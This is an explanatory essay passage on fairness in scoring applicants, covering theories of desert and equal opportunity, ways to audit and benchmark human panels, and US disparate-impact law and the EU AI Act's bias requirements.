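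David Miller, in *Principles of Social Justice* (1999), bases desert on performance that a person intends and controls. One objection is that nobody deserves their talents or the upbringing that taught them to work hard. Miller replies that if people also had to deserve everything behind a performance, nobody could deserve anything. For him, background luck matters when it clearly and directly affects how people's achievements compare. The cost of a second attempt at the test seems to meet this condition. The effect of a whole childhood is harder to judge, and so is effort, because two students who both scored 1240 may have studied for very different numbers of hours, and a university can seldom find out.

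Supporters of equality of opportunity start from the competition rather than the individual. In *The Idea of Equality* (1962), Bernard Williams imagined a society that recruits its honoured warriors only from wealthy families. Reformers open the contest to everybody, but the wealthy still win nearly every place because the rest of the population is undernourished. The contest may measure strength perfectly, yet few people would say the poor now have an equal chance. John Rawls argued that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into.

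The economist John Roemer proposed measuring this by comparing people by their rank among others from similar circumstances. If the student's accurate score of 1240 puts her ahead of 90% of students from homes and schools like hers, and it takes 1300 to be ahead of 90% of better-off students, her equal-start score is 1300. This assumes that the two groups would have done equally well from the same start, the same assumption that Friedler and colleagues call "we're all equal." Even with the higher score, a student who would have reached 1300 with better teaching still arrives with the preparation of someone who scored 1240, and may need extra help.

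Deborah Hellman's argument applies even to perfectly accurate data. In a 1997 article, Hellman discussed American insurers that charged women more, or refused to cover them, because their partners had beaten them. These women did face a higher risk, so the insurers' predictions were correct. But the insurers were using the effects of one wrong as a reason to make its victims worse off. Hellman calls this compounding injustice. *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* extends the idea to algorithms and distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate, such as reviewers' bias, from injustice that data record accurately. Better measurement can fix only the inaccurate data. Hellman treats compounding injustice as a reason against a decision, but one that other reasons may outweigh.

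One reply is that decision-makers are responsible only for how they themselves treat people. The insurer didn't beat anyone, and the university didn't underfund the school. If each institution had to allow for every earlier wrong, it would have to investigate histories it can't verify, and it would burden people who also did nothing wrong, such as an applicant who loses a place. A public programme for better schools or for victims of violence would spread the burden more widely.

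A defender of Hellman can answer that the duty is only to avoid adding to a wrong, which is a weaker duty than repairing it. That seems right for the insurer, which knows about the violence and would raise the price because of it. The reply is more convincing when the institution knows only that an applicant's skills are weak, and not why. It is least convincing when a government runs both the school and the university, because the government is then responsible for the earlier treatment.

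These positions lead to different scores, and statistics can't determine which one to use. An institution can also deliberately favour a group, as Zhang and colleagues' formula allows, but it should record that choice separately from its estimate of past bias.

### Should anyone trust the panel?

An institution that polls experts usually asks them both to choose a standard and to apply it. Admissions staff may be very good at judging whether an application shows the skill of a 1240, but they have no special authority to decide whether the university should make up for poor schools. If one expert aims for the accurate score and gives a student 1240, while another aims for the equal-start score and gives 1300, their average of 1270 matches neither standard. Someone accountable for the policy should therefore choose the standard, and the institution should write it down before the panel meets.

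Even with a written standard, the experts may share the bias they are supposed to correct. Agreement between panels is weak evidence against this. Suppose merit varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each panel adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 3. The scores of two unbiased panels have a correlation of 100/109, or 0.92. If both panels also take eight points off the quarter of applicants who are over fifty, the correlation rises to 112/121, or 0.93, because both panels make the same deduction.

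If one panel scores older applicants three points lower than another does, but the two agree on average about younger ones, at least one of them has an age bias or is applying a different standard, though the comparison doesn't show which. The comparison is most useful when the panels come from different backgrounds, because they are then less likely to share the same prejudice.

Panels can also score blind, without seeing names, ages or addresses. This helps against prejudice, although other details can reveal what was hidden, as Isley and colleagues found with redacted applications. Redacting too much can also make scores less accurate. If the panel doesn't know that the student took the test only once, for example, it can't allow for that. The institution could show the panel the number of attempts but hide her race and neighbourhood.

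The institution can check the panel more directly with a method from audit studies. It writes pairs of applications that differ only in age and mixes them into the panel's pile, placing the two in each pair far enough apart that nobody notices. If each score has a random error of 5 points, 200 pairs will measure the panel's age penalty with a standard error of 0.5, which is almost certainly enough to detect a panel that still takes three points off older applicants. The institution can also detect a change of standard, like the one in Brotto and colleagues' simulation, by slipping some old cases back into the pile and checking whether their scores have changed.

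The university can also use students' later grades to test whether the panel's scores are accurate. If they are, students with the same score should do about equally well in their courses, whether they sat the entrance test once or twice. If those who sat it once do better, the panel still underrates them. But the university sees grades only for students it admitted, and the people who give the grades may also be biased.

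A student's grades can't show that her equal-start score is wrong. The student with an equal-start score of 1300 will probably get the grades of someone who scored 1240, because the 1300 describes what she would have achieved after a different childhood. A lottery for places at better schools could show how much those schools raise scores on average, but not how much they would have raised hers.

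### Comparing auditors with a benchmark

Telukunta and Nadendla (2021), in *Non-Comparative Fairness for Human-Auditing and Its Relation to Traditional Fairness Notions*, propose a formal test for auditors. They point out that auditors disagree even after training and may be biased themselves. They start from non-comparative justice, the principle that each person should get what they deserve regardless of how anyone else is treated. Feinberg distinguished this from comparative justice in a 1974 essay.

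The test compares an auditor with a benchmark, such as a trained expert, whose biases are already known. Let f(x) be the benchmark's score for a person with file x, and g(x) the auditor's. Suppose the two always differ by less than ε, and the benchmark's scores for any two similar people differ by less than δ. Then the auditor's scores for two similar people must satisfy

|g(x₁) − g(x₂)| < δ + 2ε

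because the auditor can be up to ε too high for one person and up to ε too low for the other. An institution that will tolerate a gap of δ′ can therefore accept any auditor for whom ε is less than (δ′ − δ)/2.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. If the benchmark scores similar applicants within 2 points of each other, and the auditor always stays within 3 points of the benchmark, the auditor could still score two similar applicants almost 8 points apart. That is nearly the whole mark-down at the invented firm. To guarantee a gap below 4 points, the auditor would have to stay within 1 point of the benchmark on every case. An institution would learn more from the average difference between the auditor's scores and the benchmark's in each group. If the auditor scores older applicants 3 points below the benchmark on average and younger ones level with it, the auditor penalizes older applicants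 relative to younger ones by 3 points more than the benchmark does.

Telukunta and Nadendla recognise that, for yes-or-no decisions, the bound on similar people is useful only if the auditor and the benchmark agree on every case. Counting disagreements gives a more useful bound. If the two disagree on at most 5% of the cases in each group, the gap between the groups' approval rates under the auditor's decisions is within 10 percentage points of the gap under the benchmark's.

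The experiments used data on reoffending, credit and income, but did not test any human auditors. Instead, the researchers wrote short rules to act as auditors. The rule for income, for example, approved anyone with at least a bachelor's degree. The rules' approval rates were similar across groups, differing by no more than 7 percentage points. On the reoffending data, the rule's true positive rates differed by 12 points between the sexes and 8 between racial groups, but the paper still concludes that the rule satisfies equal opportunity.

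The larger problem is getting the benchmark, since someone has to measure its bias first. Matched pairs of applications can measure prejudice without another expert, but they can't show what score the two applications deserved.

### If nobody can verify a fair score

A sceptic could object that nobody will ever observe the fair score being estimated. Two analysts who pick different fair scores can both fit the data perfectly, so it is unclear why a court or a rejected applicant should believe either of them.

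The objection is right about individual scores, since no test can establish that the 58-year-old applicant deserved exactly 70. But an analyst who states the assumptions behind the 70 gives other people something to test. They can use matched applications to test the claim that reviewers take eight points off older applicants. Work records from a period of random hiring could contradict the claim that the firm's older applicants are as capable as its younger ones. Zhang and colleagues' assumptions about loan decisions likewise imply patterns in the approval rates that a bank can check for.

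Some assumptions will remain because the data can't test them, and the choice between an accurate and an equal-start score isn't a factual claim. A firm that refuses to choose and trains its model on the recorded 62 has still chosen a fair score, because it has assumed that its reviewers were unbiased. That assumption is as open to challenge as any other, and the firm is less likely to have written it down.

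### What the law asks

American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people worse because of a protected characteristic, as the invented firm's reviewers do. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule, such as a preference for recent graduates, that puts one group at a disadvantage without a good enough reason. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where the company required diplomas and aptitude tests without showing that they were related to the job. Congress wrote the doctrine into the employment statute in 1991. Employers can defend a rule by showing that it is job-related and necessary.

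Very roughly, the ban on disparate treatment protects a person's unprejudiced score, and disparate-impact law pushes employers towards accurate scores. Neither entitles anyone to an equal-start score. The 1991 law also forbids employers to adjust test scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, so a statistically sound correction for a whole group could be illegal, and changing the test for everyone is usually safer.

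Several federal agencies stopped using disparate impact in 2026. The Transportation Department announced in June that it was rescinding part of its rules (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). In July, the Education Department decided to count only intentional discrimination (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission followed in August (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026). It argued that disparate impact cases exceed its authority and in effect make companies decide by race (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

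The employment statute remains in force despite the agencies' decisions, so job applicants can still sue. Students have less protection because the Education Department's rules were based on Title VI, the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't bring disparate-impact claims under that law.

Under *Article 10* of the European Union's AI Act, companies that build high-risk systems, including many used for hiring, university admissions and credit, must state their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure. They must also examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs affect its future inputs, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.

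These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The same law lets companies use sensitive data, such as race or health, to find and correct bias when no other data will do. They must protect the data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once the bias is corrected.

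Article 10 doesn't specify which kind of fair score a company should aim for, and Ceccon and colleagues complain that the law doesn't define how to detect bias in practice. Technical standards are supposed to supply these details, and companies that follow the official ones will be presumed to comply with the law. By October 2026, only one standard, on quality management, had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment that month. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, argues that once the standards are adopted, their interpretation of fairness will shape what compliance means in practice.
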